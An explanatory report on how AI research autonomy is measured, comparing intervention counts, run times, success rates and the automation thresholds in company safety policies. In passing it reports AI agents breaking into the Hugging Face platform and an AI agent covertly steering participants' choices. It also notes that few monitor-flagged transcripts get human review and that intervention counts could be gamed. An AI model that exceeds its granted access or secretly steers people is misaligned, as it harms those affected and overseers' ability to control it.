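# Intervention frequency, unsupervised duration and reliability as measures of AI research autonomy

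## What is being measured when AI research is called autonomous?

AI research autonomy is the degree to which AI systems build and improve AI systems without human help. The companies that develop the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already use their own models for much of this work and publish figures on how much. Those figures matter outside the companies because many proposals to slow or pause AI development, and the companies' own safety policies, use thresholds. A threshold is a stated level of capability or automation at which a rule requires some action, such as tighter security or a halt to training. Whether a company has crossed a threshold depends on the measure used. The usual measures are how often people step in, how long a system works without them, and how often it succeeds.

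### What AI research consists of

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research by the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, decide which ideas deserve computing power and interpret unexpected results. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch runs for crashes, look for bugs and assemble datasets. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the work into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. OpenAI took these phases from Epoch AI, a research institute, which splits them into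 more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

The stages of research take very different amounts of time. When Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers in 2024, they described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result in which hypotheses come quickly and implementation takes most of the time. A system that takes over the implementation can therefore account for most of the working time in a project while a person still decides where the project goes. Anthropic and OpenAI describe roughly this situation in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts its model Claude's share of newly merged code above 80 percent in May 2026, but also reports large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals. OpenAI finds that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what its coding systems write.

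### Why anyone proposes a threshold

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, follows recent usage in calling this process recursive self-improvement.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), whose authors include senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, describes a feedback loop. Better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems, but discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. The number r compares the growth of the automated workforce with the growing difficulty of progress. After full automation,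 progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. The paper cites historical estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. At those values, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if nothing else slowed it. The paper concedes that the data are thin and that a shortage of computing power might well slow it.

Speed is dangerous mainly because it reduces human control. Toner and colleagues report that people would understand and steer less of the research, since agents would leave less time to review their work and competition would push companies not to wait. Researchers, executives and governments would also have less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. But automation could also strengthen human control. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs,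 which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that researchers who no longer write code could spend that time on checking.

Not everyone at the workshop expected an acceleration. Some participants thought that a research pipeline moves only as fast as its slowest part, so that even with coding automated, progress would be limited by the work people still have to do. Others thought that researchers would keep discovering new kinds of contribution that AI could not yet make. Each side could explain evidence that seemed to favour the other. A threshold on automation lets a rule-maker act without settling that dispute, provided that someone can tell how far automation has gone. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), there is no commonly agreed way to measure this.

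### Agents, and hours of different kinds

An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal over many steps. It might open files, run code, read the error message, change the code and run it again. An intervention is any human act during a run that changes, unblocks or approves what the agent does, such as answering its question or clicking "allow".

Most confusion about autonomy comes from figures in hours, which can measure different things. Run time is the clock time an agent works between one human input and the next. Task length is the time a skilled human would need for the task. The two can differ widely. For example, Anthropic describes an engineer who had Claude work on a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude did what the company says would normally be two to three days of work. When agents work in parallel, their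 hours can also be added together. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for a total of 800 hours, but that total does not show how long any single agent worked without human input.

Journalists mix up the time a task would take a human with the time an agent spends on it, and readers of a threshold could do the same. OpenAI reported that over half of its agents' successful 4–8 hour tasks involved at least one intervention, where "4–8 hour" referred to the estimated time a human would take. Fortune (2026) described them as tasks "that took agents between four and eight hours", but OpenAI had not claimed that the agents worked that long.

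The best source for a task's length is a human baseline, the measured time a person took to complete it. Often only an estimate is available. When Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors in April 2026, the engineer in charge estimated the equivalent human effort at four years. OpenAI's 4–8 hours are also estimates.

### One project, three measurements

Intervention frequency is the number of interventions per unit of work, where the unit might be a session, a task or an hour. Unsupervised duration is run time, usually the longest or the typical stretch. Success rate is the share of attempts at a set of tasks that meet a scoring criterion, and a reliability bar is the success rate that an agent must reach before it counts as able to do that kind of task. (The time horizon, which a later section explains, joins a success rate to a task length.)

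An invented case shows how far these can diverge. A researcher asks an agent to test whether a new way of filtering training data improves a small model and to write up the result, a project that would take a skilled person 40 hours. The agent works for 30 hours without human input and returns a draft. The researcher spots two mistakes, a comparison against the wrong model and a duplicated dataset, and tells the agent to correct them. The agent does so within minutes, and the result meets the criterion. Suppose that six of ten attempts at this project would succeed after two corrections and the other four would fail despite two corrections. The rules in the table are also invented; the next section gives the wording of real ones.

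| Rule | What the project shows | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works at least 24 hours without human input | 30 hours | Yes |
| People intervene at most once per 10 hours of task length | Twice in 40 hours | Yes |
| The agent completes 40-hour projects at least half the time, with help | 6 of 10 | Yes |
| The agent completes 40-hour projects at least 80 percent of the time, with help | 6 of 10 | No |
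| The agent completes 40-hour projects at least half the time, with no help | 0 of 10 | No |
| The agent chooses the project itself | The researcher chose it | No |

So the same agent, on the same project, can meet one threshold for autonomy and miss another. If the researcher had checked in after 10 hours and again after 20, making one correction each time, the longest unsupervised stretch would have been about 10 hours, and the agent would have failed the first rule despite being just as capable. A better model that finished the whole project in six hours would fail it too. This is a weakness of duration as a measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also warns that more capable models may finish the same work sooner and so show shorter runs.

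Success rates depend on how the scorer treats human help. In Anthropic's internal figures, a session succeeds only if another copy of Claude judges that Claude clearly did the task without requiring corrections. OpenAI counts a task as a success even if a person stepped in, and reports the interventions separately. The invented agent would score 60 percent under OpenAI's convention and 0 percent under Anthropic's.

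### What an agent can do, may do and does reliably

Some of the numbers above describe the agent, and others describe the people around it. Capability is what an agent can do under favourable conditions. Permission is what its users, its settings and company rules let it do. Reliability is how regularly it completes its tasks.

Anthropic argues from use of Claude Code, its coding product, that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, run time among the longest 0.1 percent of runs nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, whereas capability alone should have produced a jump with each new model, so Anthropic infers that users were gradually allowing more. It also compares these run times with an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems,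 that a Claude model of the time could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours with a 50 percent success rate. This comparison is weaker evidence than the smooth rise. Five hours is a task length and 45 minutes is a run time, as Anthropic points out, and an agent may do a good deal more in 45 minutes than a human would. A short run may also only mean that the user kept Claude Code's default setting, which asks for approval of each action.

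Permission can also exceed the other two. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, distinguish between doing research, reviewing it and making the decisions, and consider the handover to AI complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do all three. They propose that companies report what agents may do without approval, such as how much computing power they can use on experiments of their own choosing, separately from how autonomously the agents work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose something similar, called "AI permission lists". Separate reporting makes sense because a manager can rewrite a permission list in an afternoon without changing the model.

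It also guards against misreading a low intervention count. People may step in rarely because the agent seldom errs or because they have stopped looking closely. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's published figures that people there review about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts that automated monitors flag each week. They also cite a trial in which participants, 86 percent of the time, chose the option their AI agent was secretly favouring.

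Measuring reliability requires repeated trials, but the most striking results in this field are single demonstrations. In Anthropic's 800-hour experiment, agents recovered 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers had recovered about 23 percent in a week. This is good evidence of capability on one problem, but it doesn't show how often agents would do as well on others. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and Anthropic reports that the method did not carry over cleanly to its production-scale models.

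### Declaring a threshold crossed too early or too late

A threshold becomes usable once someone attaches a measurement and a decision rule to it, and the three together are called a trigger. A trigger can fire when the threshold has not been crossed, or fail to fire when it has.

If a trigger fires too early, a company or government holds back before it needs to. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues warn that this could delay benefits such as medical cures, and that a government could use a badly written mechanism to hold back every company except a favourite. Safety work could suffer too, since OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on keeping AI under human control. The harm from a false alarm depends on the action that follows. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, and over the next week the computing power allotted to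 Astra-class training fell by 59.2 percent, but a rise in work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. A rule like that would do fairly little harm after a false alarm because it slows work rather little, which also limits its effect when the alarm is correct.

If a threshold is set at full automation, AI could speed up research substantially before anyone acts. METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. In METR's view, the company's argument missed the possibility that AI could cause this acceleration well before it automated research fully. The workshop participants had a related concern about data on choosing research directions, which is probably the last part of research that AI will take over. That data may appear only shortly before full automation, and it may appear first inside companies that have little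 reason to share it.

Whether triggering too early or too late seems worse depends largely on where one expects the curve to go. Someone who expects a plateau will worry mainly about stopping useful work for nothing, while someone who thinks r is above 1 will worry that a few months' delay could use up most of the time left to respond. The choice of measurement also affects which error is more likely. Tests on tidy, well-specified tasks will tend to trigger early, because real research is messier. Run times from daily use will tend to trigger late wherever users hold agents back, and later still as agents get faster.

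## What do existing thresholds say about autonomy?

Anthropic published the first safety policy of its kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the thresholds for AI research mostly concern results, such as how many researchers the models could replace or how much faster AI is improving. None of the three sets its threshold by how often people step in, how long an agent runs or how often it succeeds.

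### Anthropic: replacing the staff or doubling the pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains one threshold for AI research, which either of two findings would meet. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is what the company calls "dramatic acceleration".

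To count as acceleration, AI capabilities overall must be improving at double the earlier rate, or Anthropic must expect them to. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably bring even more acceleration if it continued. Growth from hiring or extra computing power doesn't count. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic sets no minimum duration for the doubling itself.

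Doubling the overall pace of progress is a harder test than it sounds. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. A year at double that pace has to match two normal years, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If we extend the example and assume computing power still only triples, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, which would normally take three years. On these numbers, AI would have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double the overall pace. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

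Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had thresholds closer to something a tester could measure. According to the policy's version history, the original text included a task-length benchmark of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". In March 2025 the company defined two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. By February 2026 it reported that ruling out the lower level had become increasingly difficult and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0, a rewrite that took effect two weeks later, no longer had a separate entry-level threshold. Readers could not tell whether "doubling" referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, so Anthropic issued version 3.1 in April and confirmed that it meant capabilities. In the current text, Anthropic remarks that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds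 might be sensible, but it has not added any there.

In November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met, although it did not think any current model met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a prospectus amendment of 10 November in which the company based this finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but said it was uncertain. Both can be true because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects. *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News) reports that the company had admitted in an earlier filing that it had not always recognised a large acceleration promptly and might miss one in future.

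The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that METR, an outside group, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Because that is so close to double, the choice of baseline could determine whether the pace counts as having doubled.

Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stop development. Anthropic plans instead to do ambitious security research, keep full logs of its AI development, test Claude's behaviour systematically, and publish risk reports with outside review. Its stronger commitments depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic is clearly ahead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the same threshold, it promises to delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also intends to follow its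 industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it to its Astra model in September 2026. The framework includes "AI self-improvement" as a risk category with two thresholds. A model reaches High when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research, as shown either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

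OpenAI's Critical level therefore requires a sustained fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic's threshold requires a twofold one, which may be only expected. A company whose progress had sped up threefold because of AI would cross Anthropic's threshold but would not reach OpenAI's Critical level unless it also had the superhuman agent. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities when it adopted this version.

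In August 2026, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter monitoring, isolation and alignment requirements during training, but no new threshold for self-improvement.

OpenAI does refer to human help in its threshold for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, the company explains that Astra is at the Critical level because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Even this wording doesn't specify how often a person may help, so an agent that needed help at every tenth step would still fit that description.

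The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar pair of levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. It reaches the automation level when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. This differs from Anthropic's wording mostly on cost. Agents that cost three times as much as the people they replaced would meet Anthropic's condition but would hardly meet Google's.

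### Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5

Epoch AI's scale describes the division of labour between people and AI on a single task, so it is closer to intervention frequency than any company threshold. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), whose title refers to a US database of occupations, the levels run as follows:

- **0, not used:** AI adds nothing to the task.
- **1, marginal:** AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but the work proceeds as before.
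- **2, assists:** AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything.
- **3, collaborates:** AI does large chunks under close human direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together.
- **4, leads:** AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.
- **5, autonomous:** AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

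When the task is to keep a training run healthy overnight, an engineer at level 3 asks an agent to check a particular error, decides what the error means and tells the agent which part to restart. At level 4, the engineer asks only that the run stay healthy. The agent monitors it, finds the fault and proposes a restart, and the engineer approves the plan or corrects a wrong diagnosis. At level 5, the agent restarts the run itself, and the engineer may read about it in the morning.

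The scale distinguishes "collaborates" from "leads" by who coordinates the task, and "leads" from "autonomous" mainly by whether the work still depends on a person's correction and approval. It sets no numerical threshold for either boundary. If an engineer approves every restart and has never rejected one, a rater could call this level 4 because of the approvals, or level 5 because a person who always agrees is hardly involved. The scale also doesn't specify a success rate, so it is unclear how to rate an agent that works entirely alone and fails a third of the time.

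Epoch AI rates tasks one by one and calls its ratings quite subjective. Combining more than sixty ratings into one threshold would require knowing which tasks AI must take over before progress speeds up sharply. Some tasks may never need automating. AI systems may not need to write a memo summarising their results, for example, if they can share them in other ways. Epoch AI also acknowledges that AI might advance by routes that look nothing like human research, and a list built from human jobs would miss them.

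### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

OpenAI's goals for automated research define levels of autonomy, and in September 2026 OpenAI declared that it had reached one of these goals. The goals are not thresholds, because OpenAI has not committed to any required action when it reaches them.

OpenAI's description of its planned AI research intern changed over time. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In March 2026 *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the planned intern as a system that could take on a small number of specific research problems by itself. That September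 OpenAI defined it as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days.

"By itself" is a more demanding standard than "under human direction", though the earlier phrase is Heaven's and may not have been OpenAI's own. The September definition specifies a task length of a few days, but no success rate or limit on human help. The only intervention figure OpenAI discussed in its announcement was for tasks of four to eight hours.

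The description of the automated researcher changed in a similar way. Heaven wrote of a fully automated system that would tackle large, complex problems by itself. In September OpenAI described its aim for March 2028 as a researcher that can "work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Epoch AI places human supervision at level 4 of its scale, so an agent could meet OpenAI's description without reaching the level Epoch AI calls autonomous. OpenAI gives no task length or success rate for the researcher.

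### Calls to slow down

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic argues that the world should have the option to pause AI development, and that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic doesn't specify any of the three. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way that outsiders could verify. That condition depends on what competitors do, so a company could meet it at any level of automation.

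Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to InfoCom's Greek-language report *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), he also proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Neither proposal depends on AI research reaching a measured level of autonomy, although the evaluators could supply the measurements that such a threshold would need.

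Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), comes with a definite rule. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, and that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The delay applies to every new frontier model, however autonomous it is, so nobody has to measure autonomy. The rule still needs definitions of a new frontier model and of using one to improve the next. It is also fairly mild, because a company can presumably continue its research with the previous model during the wait.

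OpenAI has made two proposals of its own. The September 2026 proposal, which the InfoCom report covers, includes shared measures of progress towards self-improvement and rules on human oversight that would set off an immediate review. This is the closest any company has come to a trigger based on human involvement, but OpenAI has not proposed a level at which the review would start.

The second proposal, from 30 November, would set industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI would base them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. The first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

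Perplexity has the advantage of being a number, but it measures a model's predictions, not how the model carries out research. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It adds that OpenAI's published values come from internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

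### What the rules specify and what they leave open

In the table, "open" means that the rule or proposal gives no requirement of that kind.

| Rule or proposal | Human intervention | Run time or task length | Success rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Open | Open | Open | Models could replace all research staff within five times the cost |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Open | Open | Open | Double the rate of progress, plausibly due to AI |
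| OpenAI, High | Open | Open | Open | Worth a mid-career engineer to every researcher |
| OpenAI, Critical | Open | Open | Open | Superhuman research agent, or fivefold speed for several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Open | Open | Open | Progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Open | Open | Open | Any AI research team's work at comparable cost |
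| Epoch AI, level 3 | Close direction, no rate | Open | Open | AI does large chunks of a task |
| Epoch AI, level 4 | Correction and approval, no rate | Open | Open | AI does most of a task |
| Epoch AI, level 5 | Little or none, no rate | Open | Open | AI does the whole task |
| OpenAI, research intern | Human direction, no rate | Includes tasks of a few days | Open | Well-defined research tasks |
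| OpenAI, automated researcher | Human supervision, no rate | Open | Open | Progress on deep learning and alignment |
| Anthropic, *When AI builds itself* | Open | Open | Open | Other developers verifiably slow down |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Open | Open | Open | A slower pace and resident evaluators |
| Amodei, waiting period | Open | Open | Open | Every new frontier model |
| OpenAI, September 2026 standards | Oversight rules, no rate | Open | Open | Shared measures still to be agreed |
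| OpenAI, November 2026 limits | Open | Open | Open | Perplexity, other tests, ability to monitor |

### How one set of facts allows two verdicts

An agent might attempt ten well-defined research tasks, each of which would take a skilled researcher three days, and complete five of them, each after two human corrections. OpenAI's definition of a research intern could be read to include this agent, because it has carried out such tasks under human direction, or to exclude it, because a system that fails half the time can't be said to do the work. On Epoch AI's scale, the agent could be at level 3 if the corrections count as close direction, or at level 4 if they count as adjustments to its course.

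This agent clearly does not meet Anthropic's substitution test, because a company without people to make the corrections would not get the five results. An agent near the threshold would be harder to judge. Anthropic is unlikely to remove its researchers to see whether the models can replace them, so it would have to extrapolate from partial evidence. It would also have to choose which costs to count. OpenAI, for example, values its researchers' use of agents at the prices outside customers pay, which may be quite different from what the agents cost to run.

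The attribution requirement is also open to interpretation. In the normal year described earlier, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple. If each grew ninefold in a later year, progress would double, with half of the extra gain coming from computing power and half from better algorithms. If AI did most of the algorithmic work, a company could point to the algorithms to argue that the doubling was "substantially attributable" to automation, or to the computing power to argue that it was not.

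A threshold's effect also depends on what happens when it is unclear whether the threshold has been met. On the separate problem of security breaches, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under Anthropic's current policy, the research threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so uncertainty changes nothing unless the company chooses to act on it. Anthropic did so when it found the old entry-level threshold hard to rule out, promising a report on sabotage risk for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

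Anthropic defends the loose wording by saying it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. Its experience partly supports this. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent success rate on software tasks that take people about 12 hours, longer than the 2 to 8 hours in Anthropic's original benchmark. Yet Anthropic judged that the model could not fully automate entry-level research. The two sets of tasks differ, but a threshold fixed at 8 hours in 2023 would probably have been passed well before the development it was supposed to detect.

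When thresholds are flexible, the outcome depends on who applies them, and Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company says that third-party governance would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations across the industry. OpenAI's November proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

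## How often do humans step in, and what should be counted?

A rule-maker who wants to turn a phrase like "under human direction" into a number must choose which human acts to count and which unit of work to divide them by. Either choice can change the result by a factor of ten or turn a rising trend into a falling one.

### The kinds of intervention

People can intervene in an agent's work in at least six ways. Reviewing finished work takes human time and often leads to a correction, though it is not strictly an intervention because it happens after the run.

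| Kind | Example from a research run | Why a weak agent might still have a low count |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | Clicking "allow" before the agent deletes old model files | The user has switched off approval requests |
| Interrupting | Stopping a training run that uses the wrong dataset | Nobody is watching |
| Answering a question | Telling the agent which baseline to compare against | The agent guesses instead of asking |
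| Correcting | Telling the agent to redo a faulty analysis | Nobody has noticed the fault |
| Taking over | Rewriting the data-loading code by hand | The user abandons the task |
| Reviewing afterwards | Checking the results before using them | The user trusts the results unread |

The measured intervention rate depends heavily on which kinds of intervention are counted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. In the sessions that used Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, where a turn is one prompt and everything the agent does before it stops. In 45.7 percent of turns, they pushed back after the agent had stopped, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Counting both gives 50.2 percent, about eleven times the rate for interruptions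 alone. These figures may be inexact because a language model sorted the prompts into categories, and they may not hold for other users because these developers are early adopters.

Counting only takeovers would make agents look almost independent. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports the most serious difficulty in each task, as recalled by people who had worked with agents. Among 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, 76 percent moved forward because a person intervened, and the agent recovered by itself in 23 percent. People added context or clarified the requirements in 35.2 percent of cases, diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7 percent, and took over in only 0.7 percent. These figures cover only tasks that ran into trouble, so they do not give the share of all tasks that needed help.

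A person who steps in only once may still do much of the task. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, therefore distinguishes how often people intervene from "intervention intensity", the number of steps people take divided by the number the agent takes. If a person steps in once and takes 30 steps while the agent takes 60, the frequency is low but the intensity is 0.5.

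None of these counts includes the instructions a person writes before the run. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions on what to do and 20 percent of the decisions on how to do it. If a researcher wrote a ten-page plan and then never stepped in, the intervention count would be zero even though a person had made most of the important choices.

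The same agent looks more independent with some users than with others. Claude took about five actions per prompt with novices and twelve with experts. The gap appeared within every kind of work, so an intervention rate partly measures the user's skill.

### The unit of work

In a hypothetical example, an older and a newer agent each complete the same project, which has a task length of 40 hours. The older agent works in short turns and needs ten interventions, while the newer one does much more in each turn and needs two.

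| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10 | 2 |
| Turns | 40 | 4 |
| Sessions | 10 | 1 |
| Time the agent spends working | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| Interventions per turn | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Interventions per session | 1 | 2 |
| Interventions per hour the agent works | 0.5 | 1 |
| Interventions per project | 10 | 2 |
| Interventions per hour of task length | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The newer agent seems to need twice as much help when interventions are counted per turn, session or working hour, but it needs a fifth as much per project or per hour of task length. Both agents did the same project, so the last two rates describe the improvement correctly. The rate per project works only for comparing projects of similar size. Dividing by task length allows for differences in size and does not penalise an agent for being fast, but it depends on a human baseline or an estimate.

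Another option is to report the share of tasks with at least one intervention, as OpenAI did for tasks of four to eight hours. That measure counts one click the same as twenty corrections. It also rises with task length, even if the agent is equally good at everything. If an agent needs help at random, on average once per ten hours of task length, people will step in on about 10 percent of one-hour tasks, 45 percent of six-hour tasks and 98 percent of 40-hour tasks. A share measured at one task length therefore can't be used as a limit at another.

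### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used millions of interactions from Claude Code and the Anthropic API, which customers use to build their own agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the API it could see only individual tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. Privacy rules kept its staff from reading the data directly, so Claude classified it.

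Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with about 750 sessions. But interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users who approve each action can stop a bad one beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Suppose five actions in each turn need approval under the default settings. Over 100 turns, a user who keeps those settings approves 500 actions and, at the new users' rate, interrupts 5 times. A user who lets every action run without manual approval interrupts 9 times, at the experienced users' rate. Interruptions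 nearly double, but approvals and interruptions together fall from 505 to 9.

Product changes can also affect the number of approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a mode that uses an automated classifier to check each action for potential damage instead of asking the user to approve it.

Experience may not fully explain either trend. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Heavy users may also have differed from others from the start. The approval figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the study's publication in mid-February had averaged about five a day.

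The rise in interruptions might even disappear if they were counted per action instead of per turn. If new users resemble the novices in Anthropic's later study, with five actions per prompt, then interrupting 5 percent of turns means one interruption per 100 actions. If experienced users resemble the experts, with twelve, then interrupting 9 percent of turns means one per 133 actions. This comparison is rough, because experience is measured by number of sessions in one study and by how well the person understands the task in the other.

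On the API, 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest work, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent for complex work such as writing a compiler. This difference could arise even if agents are no better at complex work, because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and experienced users, who allow more independence, may do more of the complex work. Anthropic treats both percentages as upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

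Agents also stop on their own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). Another 12 percent of stops were requests for missing passwords or access, which users could prevent by setting up the project properly. Of the human interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 percent, the user had enough help to carry on alone.

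Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found the opposite, and they describe the difference as surprising. The two studies cover different users, and it remains unclear how often the agent asks. It is also unclear whether asking less would be an improvement. A threshold that counted questions as interventions would reward an agent for guessing, and a company could lower its count by training the agent not to ask.

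Anthropic also counted how often its own staff intervened. Between August and December 2025, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell only because people had stopped paying attention. But Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and the intervention average includes easier sessions that the success rate leaves out. The average also doesn't show whether sessions became longer or shorter.

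### How much human time each intervention takes

Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's time horizon research, argues that an agent needing half as many interventions would still need more than half as much human work. He expects that such an agent will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more labour.

Suppose that in the invented 40-hour project, each of the older agent's ten interventions takes six minutes, for a total of one hour. The newer agent needs only two interventions, but each takes two hours because a person has to read through a long series of experiments to find the mistake. The newer agent therefore needs a fifth as many interventions but takes up four hours of human time, four times as much as the older one.

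The example shows only that Kwa could be right. Total time is the number of interventions multiplied by their average length, so halving the number halves the total only if the average stays the same. For Anthropic's staff, the drop from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions would have saved no time if the average intervention had become about 64 percent longer, for example by going from six minutes to just under ten. Anthropic published the counts without the durations.

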